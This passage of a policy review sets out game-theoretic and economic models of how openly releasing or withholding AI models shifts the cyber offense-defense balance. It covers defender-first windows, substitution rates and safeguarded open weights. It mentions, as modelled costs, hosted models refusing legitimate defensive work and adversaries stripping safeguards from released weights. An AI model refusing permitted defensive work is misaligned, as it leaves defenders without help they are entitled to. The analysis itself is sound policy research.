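### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

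Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both become more capable, which is roughly what open release brings about. They modeled a conflict as a function that gives the attacker's expected success from each side's investment. Holding the ratio of investments fixed, for instance at one to one, shows how that success changes as both investments grow.

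Their main cyber example concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D of them at random and closes them. For any flaw the attacker has found, the chance that the defender has also found it is D/N. As long as neither side has found everything, this gives:

zero-days left to the attacker = A × (N − D) / N

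For a system with 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws that each side finds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days left to the attacker | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put little effort into finding software flaws, they find mostly different ones, so more effort by both sides gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, more effort by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the defending army leaves gaps along its border until it is large enough to cover it.

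A release seldom gives attackers and defenders equal gains from the same starting point, so whether it helps or harms can depend on who already had good tools. In one invented case with 10 flaws, a sophisticated adversary with its own tools finds 6 and poorly equipped defenders find 2, which leaves an expected 4.8 zero-days. Publication raises the adversary's finds to 7 and the defenders' to 5, and the expected number of zero-days falls to 3.5. In a second case, also with 10 flaws, well-equipped defenders find 5 and unskilled attackers find 1, which leaves 0.5. Publication raises the defenders' finds to 6 and the attackers' to 5, and the expected number rises to 2.

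Open release might also lead attackers and defenders to find many of the same flaws, because they could use the same model. The formula assumes that they search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that a stronger correlation between discoveries favors the defender, because a flaw that both sides find is not a zero-day. If both sides put in equal effort and found exactly the same flaws, no zero-days would be left.

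The shift toward defense requires that a defender can cover every route of attack, which is unlikely with missiles. If each defensive missile stops its target 80% of the time and every missile that gets through hits, an average of 2 get through when each side fires 10, and 20 when each side fires 100. More investment on both sides helps the attacker at every level. Biology may be similar. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that leading developers can often use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones that have spread. They make an exception for fields such as biotechnology, where even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

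### A flaw found is not yet a flaw closed

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue that AI has made the work after discovery the bottleneck. AI makes it easy to report possible flaws, but someone still has to confirm each one, write and review a patch, and release it. Mozilla, which has the staff and testing systems for this work, fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026. Many open-source projects have few maintainers and do not gain more when reports increase.

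A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Let s be the share of the flaws they find that defenders repair before anyone exploits them. If each side finds x flaws, then:

flaws still open to the attacker = x × (1 − s × x / N)

With 10 flaws in total (N = 10) and defenders repairing 90% of those they find (s = 0.9), the attacker has 2.75 usable flaws when each side finds 5 and only 1 when each side finds all 10. With s = 0.4, the attacker's usable flaws rise from 4 to 6. In general, if defenders repair less than half of the flaws they find, greater effort on both sides helps the attacker until both have found every flaw.

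*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a flaw that can draw more attackers for as long as it stays unpatched. The expected number of successful attacks remains finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching. An AI model that only finds flaws would therefore be of little use to an organization that is already behind on patches. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense, because any investment by an attacker pays off against a company that invests nothing.

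### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

Garfinkel and Dafoe take each side's investment as given. Commey instead models how a release policy changes what each side has. A laboratory already has a model that is useful for both attack and defense, and an imagined planner compares four policies:

- Under controlled access, the laboratory offers the model only through hosted or gated access.
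- Under defender-first release, selected defenders get the model at once, and the laboratory publishes the weights after a period of up to two years.
- With safeguarded open weights, the laboratory immediately publishes a model that has safeguards by default.
- With minimally restricted open weights, it immediately publishes the model with few safeguards.

The policies affect three groups: sophisticated adversaries, defenders, and opportunistic misusers. Sophisticated adversaries and defenders can both look for an adequate substitute while the laboratory withholds its model. The defenders are a large, scattered population, such as maintainers of open-source software and security staff at ordinary organizations. Opportunistic misusers don't look for substitutes. Their number grows as access gets easier, so Commey represents them by a yearly cost that depends on the policy.

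Commey treats the time a group needs to find a substitute as random, with the same chance of success in every short interval, however long the group has already searched. This is an exponential distribution, described by a single number, the substitution rate λ (lambda). The average wait is 1/λ years. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait 1.05 years on average, and defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years.

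If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. In an invented breakdown, an adversary's total rate of 0.95 might consist of 0.20 for theft, 0.35 for copying a hosted model's behavior and 0.40 for a rival's release. Commey also shows why rates might differ between groups. Each group chooses how hard to look for a substitute, and it looks harder when access is worth more to it or when searching takes fewer resources. A state agency willing to steal a model is likely to have a higher rate than a volunteer who maintains a software library.

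Analysts disagree about whether to take rivals' releases into account when assessing a release. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that others may soon publish the same research, but they tell researchers to disregard this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Each approach is reasonable for a different decision-maker. A laboratory that can't influence its rivals should take their releases into account, since they will happen anyway, but a regulator whose rule would bind all the laboratories should not, because the rule would also change what the rivals do.

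### What withholding takes from each group

Commey's first result compares how long each group has the capability. It uses a discount rate ρ (rho) of 0.35 a year. A group that gets a substitute at time T has it from then on, and the discounted value of that access is e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all the possible values of T gives:

average discounted access under withholding = λ / [ρ × (λ + ρ)]

If the laboratory publishes at once, both groups have access from the start, which is worth 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. The difference between the two expressions is what withholding takes away from a group, and it simplifies to 1/(λ + ρ). At the baseline this gives:

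| Group | Substitution rate | Discounted years of access if the model is withheld | Discounted years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 2.09 | 0.77 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Opportunistic misusers | about 0 | about 0 | about 2.86 |

The last row applies the formula to a group that cannot get a substitute. This group loses by far the most from withholding, which is the main security argument for withholding a model. Of the other two groups, sophisticated adversaries have more access than defenders under withholding if and only if the adversaries' substitution rate is higher, because λ/(λ + ρ) rises with λ.

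The second result concerns a particular date instead of the whole future. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publication gives the model to everyone who would still lack one, so if the model is worth q units of capability to the group:

expected capability that publication adds at time t = q × e^(−λt)

Suppose the model is equally useful to sophisticated adversaries and defenders, with q = 1. After one year, publication adds 0.39 units for the adversaries (e^−0.95) and 0.50 for the defenders (e^−0.70). After three years it adds only 0.06 and 0.12, because most members of both groups would have found a substitute by then. For opportunistic misusers, it adds close to a full unit at either date.

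At the baseline, defenders gain more from publication than sophisticated adversaries do, but opportunistic misusers gain more than either. Whether publication is worthwhile depends on how much harm each group prevents or causes with a unit of capability. If defenders prevent as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries cause, publication has a surplus of only 0.11 after one year. For publication to be worthwhile, the harm from opportunistic misusers and the harm from being unable to recall the model would together have to be smaller than that.

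### Cases in which the result reverses

The advantage for defenders depends on their being slower than attackers to find substitutes, and sometimes they are faster. In Commey's example, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5. After one year, publication has added 0.82 units for the adversaries and 0.22 for the defenders, so the adversaries gain about 3.7 times as much. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case where this is plausible. When attackers target a large online platform, the defender is a technology company with many AI researchers, which is more likely than the attackers to develop the relevant knowledge itself.

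Adversaries can also gain more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defense. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (at rates of 2 and 0.5), but the model is worth 5 units to adversaries and 1 unit to defenders. After a year, publication has added 0.68 units for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders.

A smaller version of the same reversal occurs in the paper's baseline, where the model is worth 1.10 units to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. With these values, publication adds more to adversaries' capability than to defenders' for about the first seven months. After that, it adds more to defenders'. A planner who cares most about the months right after a release would therefore reach a different conclusion from one who looks several years ahead.

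### From capability to welfare

In Commey's welfare formula, harm has two parts. Opportunistic misuse costs 0.62 a year with minimally restricted weights, 0.24 with safeguards, which Commey assumes deter 62% of it, and 0.02 under controlled access. The other part comes from the contest between sophisticated adversaries and defenders and depends on the gap between their capabilities. In the formula for the gap, each group's term counts only from the moment it has the model or a substitute:

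gap = starting gap + q(adversaries) − [q(defenders) + η × n]

Here n is reach, the breadth of defenders taking part, and η measures how much extra protection comes from wide participation. Commey sets n at 0.18 for controlled access, 0.48 for the selected defenders and 1.00 for open weights. With safeguards, defenders lose 13% of their capability because the model sometimes refuses legitimate work. Harm rises at an increasing rate as the gap widens.

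The table breaks down the baseline result, calculated with the paper's formulas. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between policies mean anything.

| Policy | Benefits | Harm from the contest | Opportunistic misuse | One-time loss and cost of delay | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.62 | 0.07 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Defender-first release (1.72 years) | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −1.07 |
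| Safeguarded open weights | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.38 | −1.11 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.52 | −1.96 |

In Commey's model, defender-first release does slightly better than safeguarded open weights. The best length for the defender-first period is close to the two-year maximum he set, so he warns against reading it as a recommendation.

The breakdown also shows why safeguarded weights beat controlled access. They reduce harm from the contest by 0.59 and increase opportunistic misuse by 0.60, so total harm is almost the same under both policies. They win at these values because their benefits, such as privacy, competition and local control, are 0.74 higher, which more than makes up for the one-time loss of 0.38. But the benefit figures are assumptions too, and controlled access would win if the advantage in benefits were half as large.

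The reduction in harm from the contest also depends on wide participation producing extra protection. If it produces none (η is zero), harm from the contest is 1.76 with safeguarded weights and 1.71 with controlled access, even though adversaries still find substitutes faster than defenders do. Controlled access then has higher welfare. Much of the argument for release therefore depends on whether thousands of additional defenders would find and repair problems that a few selected ones would miss.

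### When broad release overtakes control

Commey's third result concerns how quickly adversaries must find substitutes before broad release becomes better than controlled access. It uses a simpler version of the model, in which each unit of adversary capability adds a fixed amount of harm α and each unit of defender capability removes a fixed amount β. The ratio α/β represents the offense-defense balance.

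Once the weights are public, adversaries have the model, so their substitution rate no longer affects welfare. Under controlled access, a higher rate means more harm. Broad release therefore becomes more attractive, relative to control, as the rate rises:

advantage of release = advantage if adversaries never found a substitute + (α × q / ρ) × λ / (λ + ρ)

Here λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and q is the model's usefulness to them. The last fraction is 0 when adversaries never find a substitute and approaches 1 when they find one almost immediately. If control is better in the first case and release is better in the second, the two policies are equally good at exactly one threshold rate, below which control is better and above which release is better.

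With α and β both set to 1 and the other parameters at their baseline values, the threshold for safeguarded weights is 0.39 per year, or an average wait of about 2.6 years. The assumed rate of 0.95 is well above this threshold, so release is the better choice. To justify withholding under these assumptions, a laboratory would need evidence that sophisticated adversaries would take years to find a substitute.

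But there may be no threshold. The last term can never exceed α × q / ρ, which is 3.14 here, however fast adversaries are. If opportunistic misuse is harmful enough, release stays worse than control even when adversaries already have a perfect substitute. In this example, that happens if the yearly harm from misuse before safeguards exceeds about 2.16 (three and a half times the baseline), or if the one-time loss is about five times the baseline. Large enough benefits, by contrast, make release better even if adversaries would never find a substitute. Whether adversaries will get the capability anyway determines which choice is better only between these extremes.

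The fourth result is that higher participation by defenders, η, lowers the threshold as long as release reaches enough additional defenders to outweigh the friction from safeguards. In the example, reducing η from 0.55 to 0.20 raises the threshold from 0.39 to 1.13. This is above the assumed rate for adversaries, so control becomes the better policy.

Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model can't take this capability away, but it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Safeguarded release is better if its net yearly gain (the extra benefits, plus the harm that defenders can now prevent, minus the extra opportunistic misuse) exceeds the discount rate ρ times the one-time loss. With a discount rate of 0.35 and a loss of 0.38, the net gain would have to exceed 0.13 a year.

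### Why removable safeguards can still pay

In Commey's model, releasing a model with safeguards can be worthwhile even though sophisticated adversaries freely strip them out, because the safeguards still deter opportunistic misusers. They also cause friction for legitimate users and a small loss of other benefits, so minimally restricted weights are better when there is little misuse to deter.

At the baseline, safeguarded weights are better than minimal restrictions as long as the safeguards deter at least 14% of opportunistic misuse. They are better than controlled access only if the safeguards deter at least 42%. The assumed figure is 62%.

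The deterrence figure, which Commey treats as constant, is one of the weaker assumptions, because casual users can download copies whose safeguards someone else has already removed. These copies are often of older or smaller models, and running a large one takes expensive hardware, so some deterrence remains. But each new altered copy lowers it, so a laboratory can't assume that deterrence will stay at its release-day level.

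### What happens across 2,048 sets of assumptions

Commey's baseline values are illustrative and don't come from data. To see how much they matter, he varied thirteen inputs at once, including the substitution rates, the cost of misuse, the value of wide participation and the benefits of openness. He computed the best policy for 2,048 combinations spread evenly over the chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, defender-first release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

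These percentages measure how much of the chosen range favors each policy. They are not probabilities, because nobody knows which parts of the range are more likely to contain the real values. They also depend on the ranges chosen, as Commey showed by changing them. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases. With wider ranges, it was best in 32.3%, nearly as many as safeguarded weights (33.4%). The wider ranges include more cases of severe misuse and of large losses from irreversibility, which favor controlled access.

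A debate only about how quickly adversaries can catch up would miss the inputs with the largest effects on the results. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter of the range for adversary substitution and 12.9% in the fastest. The cost of opportunistic misuse had a much larger effect, raising control's share from 2.5% in the lowest quarter to 38.2% in the highest. The benefits from openness also mattered more than substitution speed, lowering control's share from 31.5% to 6.5%. Safeguarded weights gained most from the value of wide participation, which raised their share from 26.8% to 60.4%.

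Defender-first release was best in 642 cases, but 118 of those were practically ties, with a margin of less than 0.01. To test the assumption that everyone can use published weights immediately, Commey separately added delays of up to nine months to the baseline case. Immediate safeguarded release then beat defender-first release only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. The probability that selected defenders finish their work before adversaries catch up is a separate calculation.

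### A comparison of policies, not an equilibrium

Commey calls his work a "decision-theoretic comparison of policy outcomes". In it, adversaries and defenders each choose how hard to look for a substitute, but they don't react to each other or look harder when the laboratory tightens its policy. The laboratory doesn't choose anything, since the planner only ranks the outcomes. Commey leaves a full Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the groups respond to the laboratory's policy, for later work.

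These reactions could change the results. A model that only a few defenders have is worth more to a thief than one that anyone can download, so strict withholding might raise the adversaries' substitution rate. The analysis also assumes that the two groups' waiting times are independent. But if a rival publishes a comparable model, both groups get it on the same day, and withholding gives neither a lead from then on. A theft helps only the thief, unless the thief leaks the weights. The lead that withholding gives adversaries therefore comes mainly from private routes such as theft, and the total substitution rate may be a poor measure of it.

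Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also leaves out what attackers can learn from defenders. In the model, zero-days disappear when a defender patches them, but in practice a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and organizations that are slow to install it remain exposed.

### The quantities that nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and that nobody has measured:

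- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long defenders of different kinds take, and what it costs them, to get a substitute they may legally use
- how long it takes to turn access to a model into tested protection that is in place
- how many attackers can act only because of an easy public release, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra defensive work comes from wider participation, and how the cost of turning capability into attack compares with the cost of turning it into protection
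- how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether sensitive evidence can stay inside the defender's own systems

Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are relevant to the substitution rates but not enough to determine them. The lag between two release dates doesn't show when a particular agency or hospital could use a comparable model, and it covers only one of the routes that contribute to the total rate.

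The relative cost of attack and defense is especially hard to estimate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI models on hacking contests and on the investigation of simulated intrusions. Spending more on computing raised some models' success in the contests but didn't improve the investigations in the same way. Success in the investigations depended more on using tools carefully and finding the right records. This suggests that extra resources may help attackers more than defenders. However, some models scored low on the contests mainly because they refused the tasks, and models scored high on one investigation test without using any tools, which suggests that they had seen the material before.

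Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine common arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and asked how better AI would change each. They include the arguments that attackers need only one success and choose when to strike, and that defenders decide how their networks are built and can watch what happens in them. Lohn concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. If expert-level AI became widely available, small organizations might protect themselves as well as large companies do now, and their smaller networks might even make them harder targets. But good attackers can reportedly breach any target given enough time, so expert AI attackers might often succeed even against expert AI defenders.

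According to a report from CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws, but this advantage is "far from guaranteed". One difficulty is that defenders need reliable tools more than attackers do. Bengio and colleagues note that the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools makes it hard for critical services to adopt them, while an attacker can try again after a failure. A hospital that downloads a capable open-weight model on the day of its release may need months of testing before it lets the model change anything on its network. In Commey's model, immediate release is worse than giving defenders a head start when defenders take longer than attackers to use a released model, as the hospital does here.

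## Models of giving defenders the model first

A hospital that needs months to test a new model would benefit from having it before attackers do. Defender-first release gives selected defenders that time. The policy resembles the practice of security researchers who give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modeled the delay before a software flaw is published as a game between a coordinator, who sets the publication date, and the software's maker, who decides when to release a patch. In their model, the best policy is to publish after a limited delay. Publishing at once gives attackers the flaw before anyone can fix it. If the flaw is never published, the maker has much less reason to hurry, because its customers bear most of the losses if someone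 else finds the flaw first.

An invented example shows both effects. A maker can patch a flaw in 60 days for $3 million or in 200 days for $1 million. Until the flaw is patched, customers lose an expected $50,000 a day while it is secret and $1 million a day once it is public. The maker bears a tenth of those losses.

| Publication | What the maker does | Cost to the maker | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
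| At once | Patches in 60 days | $9 million | $63 million |
| After 60 days | Patches in 60 days | $3.3 million | $6 million |
| Never | Patches in 200 days | $2 million | $11 million |

The usual delay before a flaw is made public is now 90 days, sometimes with 30 more. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, the delay works if attackers don't already know the flaw, the maker patches it before others rediscover it, and users have time to install the patch before attackers use it to find the flaw. AI makes all three less likely to hold, because models can easily rediscover flaws and can turn a patch into an attack within hours. Attackers don't yet seem to be making full use of this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, found that the time from disclosure to attack has not shortened noticeably, at least for attacks that the US government's cybersecurity agency has confirmed.

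Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) adds users who may not bother to install an update. In that game, disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can easily search for new flaws. Otherwise, the update reveals a flaw they would not have looked for. Easy AI search therefore strengthens the case for disclosing flaws, but it also means that secrecy no longer gives defenders much of a lead. *The Oracle's Gambit* starts from this problem and examines whether defenders can instead gain a lead by getting the better model first.

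### A race between patch and exploit

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a laboratory with a new model commits to a window of W rounds. Defenders get the model at once, and attackers get it when the window ends. A window of zero is a public release. The laboratory can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole game, which the paper calls an embargo. The game lasts 48 rounds, each representing a week.

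One defender and one attacker race to patch or exploit one or more software flaws. Each week, each side takes one action on one flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a working method of attack. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then install the patch at a steady rate over nine weeks. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also use it to build an exploit.

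A player's model determines the chance that each step succeeds in a given week. These are some of the rates in the paper, for OpenAI's older GPT-4o and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview:

| Step | Player | GPT-4o | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | Attacker | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
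| Build an exploit from a patch | Attacker | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | Defender | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | Defender | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Shipping a tested patch always succeeds. An attacker with an exploit can use it every week, and each attack does damage equal to the share of users who have not installed the patch. The two payoffs are:

defender welfare = −(total damage) − 0.05 × (number of actions the defender takes)

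laboratory's payoff = defender welfare − 0.05 × (number of weeks it keeps the model from attackers)

### Solving the game from its last round

A player's best move depends on what will happen later, so the calculation starts with the last week. In that week, only an attacker who already has an exploit can do any damage, which determines the value of every possible position. With two weeks left, each move leads to positions whose values are already known, and the same step is repeated back to the first week.

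In one example with a single flaw, there are three weeks left and both players have Mythos Preview. The attacker has found the flaw but has no exploit yet, and the defender has a tested patch.

- If the defender never ships the patch, the attacker has a 0.26 chance of getting an exploit this week and attacking twice. If that fails, it has another 0.26 chance next week and can attack once. Expected damage is 0.26 × 2 + 0.74 × 0.26 × 1 = 0.71.
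- If the defender ships now, 11% of users have the patch next week and 22% the week after. An attacker who succeeds this week does 0.89 + 0.78 = 1.67 in damage. One who fails can use the patch next week, with a 0.29 chance of success, and then does 0.78. Expected damage is 0.26 × 1.67 + 0.74 × 0.29 × 0.78 = 0.60.

If the defender waited a week to ship, the attacker could not use the patch, but expected damage would be 0.66 because fewer users would have installed it. The defender therefore ships now, which gives the position a value of −0.60. This value is then used to calculate the values of positions with four weeks left.

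In most positions, both players choose at the same time from several possible moves. Each such position is a small game in which one side's loss is the other's gain, and the best strategy may be to choose at random between moves. The value of the first position is the expected damage from a given window. The laboratory repeats the calculation for every window and for the embargo, and chooses the option with the highest payoff.

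### The lead matters more than the level

The main results compare who has which model:

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Attacks per week | Defender welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.27 | −13.79 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 0.34 | −13.22 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | −9.47 |

When both attackers and defenders move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and defender welfare hardly changes. Patches come sooner, which limits the damage from each attack, but exploits come sooner too, and users install patches no faster. When only the defender has Mythos Preview, defender welfare improves by 3.75.

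*The Oracle's Gambit* attributes the first result to the defender having more steps to complete, but its rates suggest that this is only part of the reason. The average number of weeks a step takes is 1 divided by its weekly chance of success. With GPT-4o on both sides, an attacker needs about 39 weeks on average to get an exploit and a defender about 35 to ship a patch, so the defender finishes first despite having more steps. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 7 weeks and the defender 10. The order changes because the estimated chance of writing an exploit rises more than sixfold, while the chance of writing a patch rises less than fourfold. A future model that mainly improved patching and testing could reverse the result.

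When the step is from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview and there are two flaws, the laboratory's best window of defender-only access is 24 weeks. Compared with public release, this window raises defender welfare by 3.48, while the laboratory loses 1.2 from the delay. Keeping attackers on Opus 4.6 for all 48 weeks would add only about 0.27 to defender welfare and another 1.2 to the laboratory's loss. An embargo does worse than the window because defenders also go without the better model.

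The laboratory in this game counts all of the defenders' welfare as its own, which is a generous assumption. If it counted less than about a third of that welfare (1.2 / 3.48), it would rather release at once than wait 24 weeks, though a shorter window might still be worthwhile. *The Oracle's Gambit* acknowledges that a real laboratory may choose a window that is too short for society.

### How firm is the 24-week window?

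The model's assumptions almost guarantee that some window beats public release. Defenders have the new model from the first week either way, so a window can only weaken the attacker. The only cost of delay is the laboratory's 0.05 a week, a twentieth of the damage from one attack on users with no patch. No public data supports that figure. The paper tried a range of costs and chose one at which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum.

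The best window also depends on the number of flaws. It is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two. The paper allows at most three because the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of flaws, but a large program may have hundreds. So the 24 weeks can't serve as a recommendation for any real release, and the paper says that its model identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

A panel of five copies of GPT-5.1, each told to play a different kind of security expert, estimated the weekly success rates from benchmark results. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), who both also worked on *The Oracle's Gambit*, introduced this method in *Scalable Delphi*. They tested it by hiding one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asking a panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. The estimates from the two strongest models they tried were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average,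 much better than simple guesses. But there is no similar test for the rates in the game, because nobody has observed the weekly chance that an attacker with a given model writes an exploit.

To allow for errors in the rates, *The Oracle's Gambit* drew 150 sets of rates for each step from one model to the next, using the panel's disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. A window was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. These percentages are probably too high. Lorenz and Fritz found that a panel's spread only partly tracks its uncertainty, and that the ranges panelists gave contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. In one of their tests, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. The panel in *The Oracle's Gambit* runs entirely on GPT-5.1, so its spread leaves out differences between models, which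 were the larger source of disagreement in that test.

Records of actual repairs also raise doubt about how much better models speed up patching. The game's rates imply that writing, testing and shipping a patch takes about 143 days on average with GPT-4o, 60 with Opus 4.6 and 49 with Mythos Preview. *SoK* examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to software makers. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. Google has become somewhat faster at fixing flaws in its Chrome browser, with a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 compared with 50 in 2020–2023, and it fixed flaws credited to AI systems in 16 to 26 days. But Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found no clear speedup in fixing flaws reported by outsiders, even at firms with early access to Mythos Preview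 through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defender-first program. If better models speed up repairs less than the panel assumed, defenders need a longer lead to get the same protection.

### Public release and open weights are not the same

*The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that public release gives attackers the model's full capability, whether they download the weights or use a hosted service. This is realistic for open weights but less so for hosted access, where the provider's safeguards would keep some of the capability from attackers. The game therefore probably overstates the value of giving defenders early access before a hosted release.

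The game also leaves out irreversibility, opportunistic misuse and the benefits of running a model locally, which all matter more for open weights. The window ends on schedule and cannot be extended if defenders are behind. A laboratory could use the game to compare early access for defenders with immediate access for everyone, but it would need other evidence to decide whether to release open weights or a hosted service when the window ends.

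### When attackers find another source

An early-access window gives defenders a lead only as long as attackers can't get the capability elsewhere. *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that the attacker has only the older model until the window closes, regardless of what rivals publish or how valuable the new model would be to a thief.

Commey drops this assumption. Selected defenders get the model at the start and take a random time to turn it into protection, with a deployment rate μ (mu). Meanwhile, sophisticated adversaries look for an adequate substitute at rate λ (lambda). The window succeeds if the defenders finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before its τ (tau) years end.

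At any time t, the chance that the defenders finish in the next instant is proportional to μ × e^(−μt), and the chance that the adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives:

chance of success = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

The first part of the formula is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the second part lowers that chance because the window ends. In Commey's baseline, the defenders take 0.4 years on average (μ = 2.5) and the adversaries 1.05 years (λ = 0.95), so the defenders win within a one-year window with a probability of 0.70. If the defenders take two years on average and the adversaries three months, the probability is 0.11. The table gives the formula's results for these and other cases.

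| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to find a substitute | 90-day window | 24-week window | One-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 2 years | 13 months | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 5 months | 3 months | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 years | 3 months | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

When adversaries are fast, extending the window beyond a few months adds almost nothing. Faster deployment helps in every row, so a laboratory might achieve more by paying for patch testing than by waiting longer. Commey also shows that if a head start is the window's only benefit and delay does some harm, the best window shrinks to zero as substitution speeds up. In his full model, a long window can still be worthwhile because it also postpones opportunistic misuse and the loss from being unable to recall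 the weights.

The baseline may overestimate how long adversaries take to get a substitute. Commey cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that were the adversaries' average delay, a one-year window would succeed with a probability of 0.45 to 0.58 instead of 0.70. The result also depends on how the delay is distributed. The formula allows a substitute to arrive within days, which is more realistic for theft than for a rival's release. If a substitute always took exactly four months, the probability would be 0.57, and if it always took exactly seven, 0.77.

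By the same reasoning, defenders' lead may end before the 24-week window does. At Commey's baseline rate, adversaries have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within the 24 weeks, and the lead lasts 136 days on average instead of 168. If adversaries take three months on average to find one, the chance is 84% and the lead lasts 77 days on average.

Despite this difference, in both models giving everyone the model at once gives up a lead that defenders could use, and delay has costs that eventually outweigh the gain. The value of the window also depends largely on how quickly defenders can turn a model into installed patches. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the laboratory controls the attackers' access, so a longer window always means a longer lead, whereas in Commey's model it controls only one of several sources of access.

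### A deadline or a test of readiness

Both models leave out the effect that mattered most to Arora and colleagues, that a deadline makes people work faster. In *The Oracle's Gambit* the defender has no reason to work slowly, and Commey's deployment rate doesn't depend on the window's length. If it did, a longer window could do harm. For example, if defenders took five months on average with a one-year window but ten months with a two-year window, their chance of success against Commey's baseline adversaries would fall from 0.70 to 0.55.

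Commey recommends ending a window when defenders have achieved results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than on a set date. A forum post, *Thoughts on open source AI*, proposes a stricter condition for open weights. Before publication, someone would test what new harms the model makes possible, tell the people affected and help them prepare. The developer could publish only once society could withstand those harms, even if that took a decade or never happened.

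The author, who only half endorses the post, recognizes that this removes the pressure of a deadline. Companies that benefit from a rival's model staying private could put off their repairs indefinitely, so the author suggests that governments fine companies that are too slow. A reader objected that nobody would have a reason to certify that society was ready, so the rule might in practice ban open release. A fixed date avoids both problems but lets the release go ahead even if defenders are unprepared. A date is therefore easier to justify for software flaws, where makers mostly need a reason to hurry, than for a capability such as designing a pathogen, where there may be no remedy when the date arrives.

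## Models of many developers who can each release

A release date or readiness test binds only the developer that adopts it. If ten companies have comparable models, no single company can keep the capability private, because even if nine hold their models back, the tenth can release its own.

Several developers were already in this position in August 2025. Zhang reports that before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on the practical knowledge that dangerous biological work requires. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 performed comparably. If any one of the three developers had withheld its model, the other two models would still have been available.

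A developer may publish a harmful model because it misjudges the effects, or because it gains from publishing even though others lose. The two causes need different remedies, and researchers have modeled them separately.

### The most optimistic developer decides

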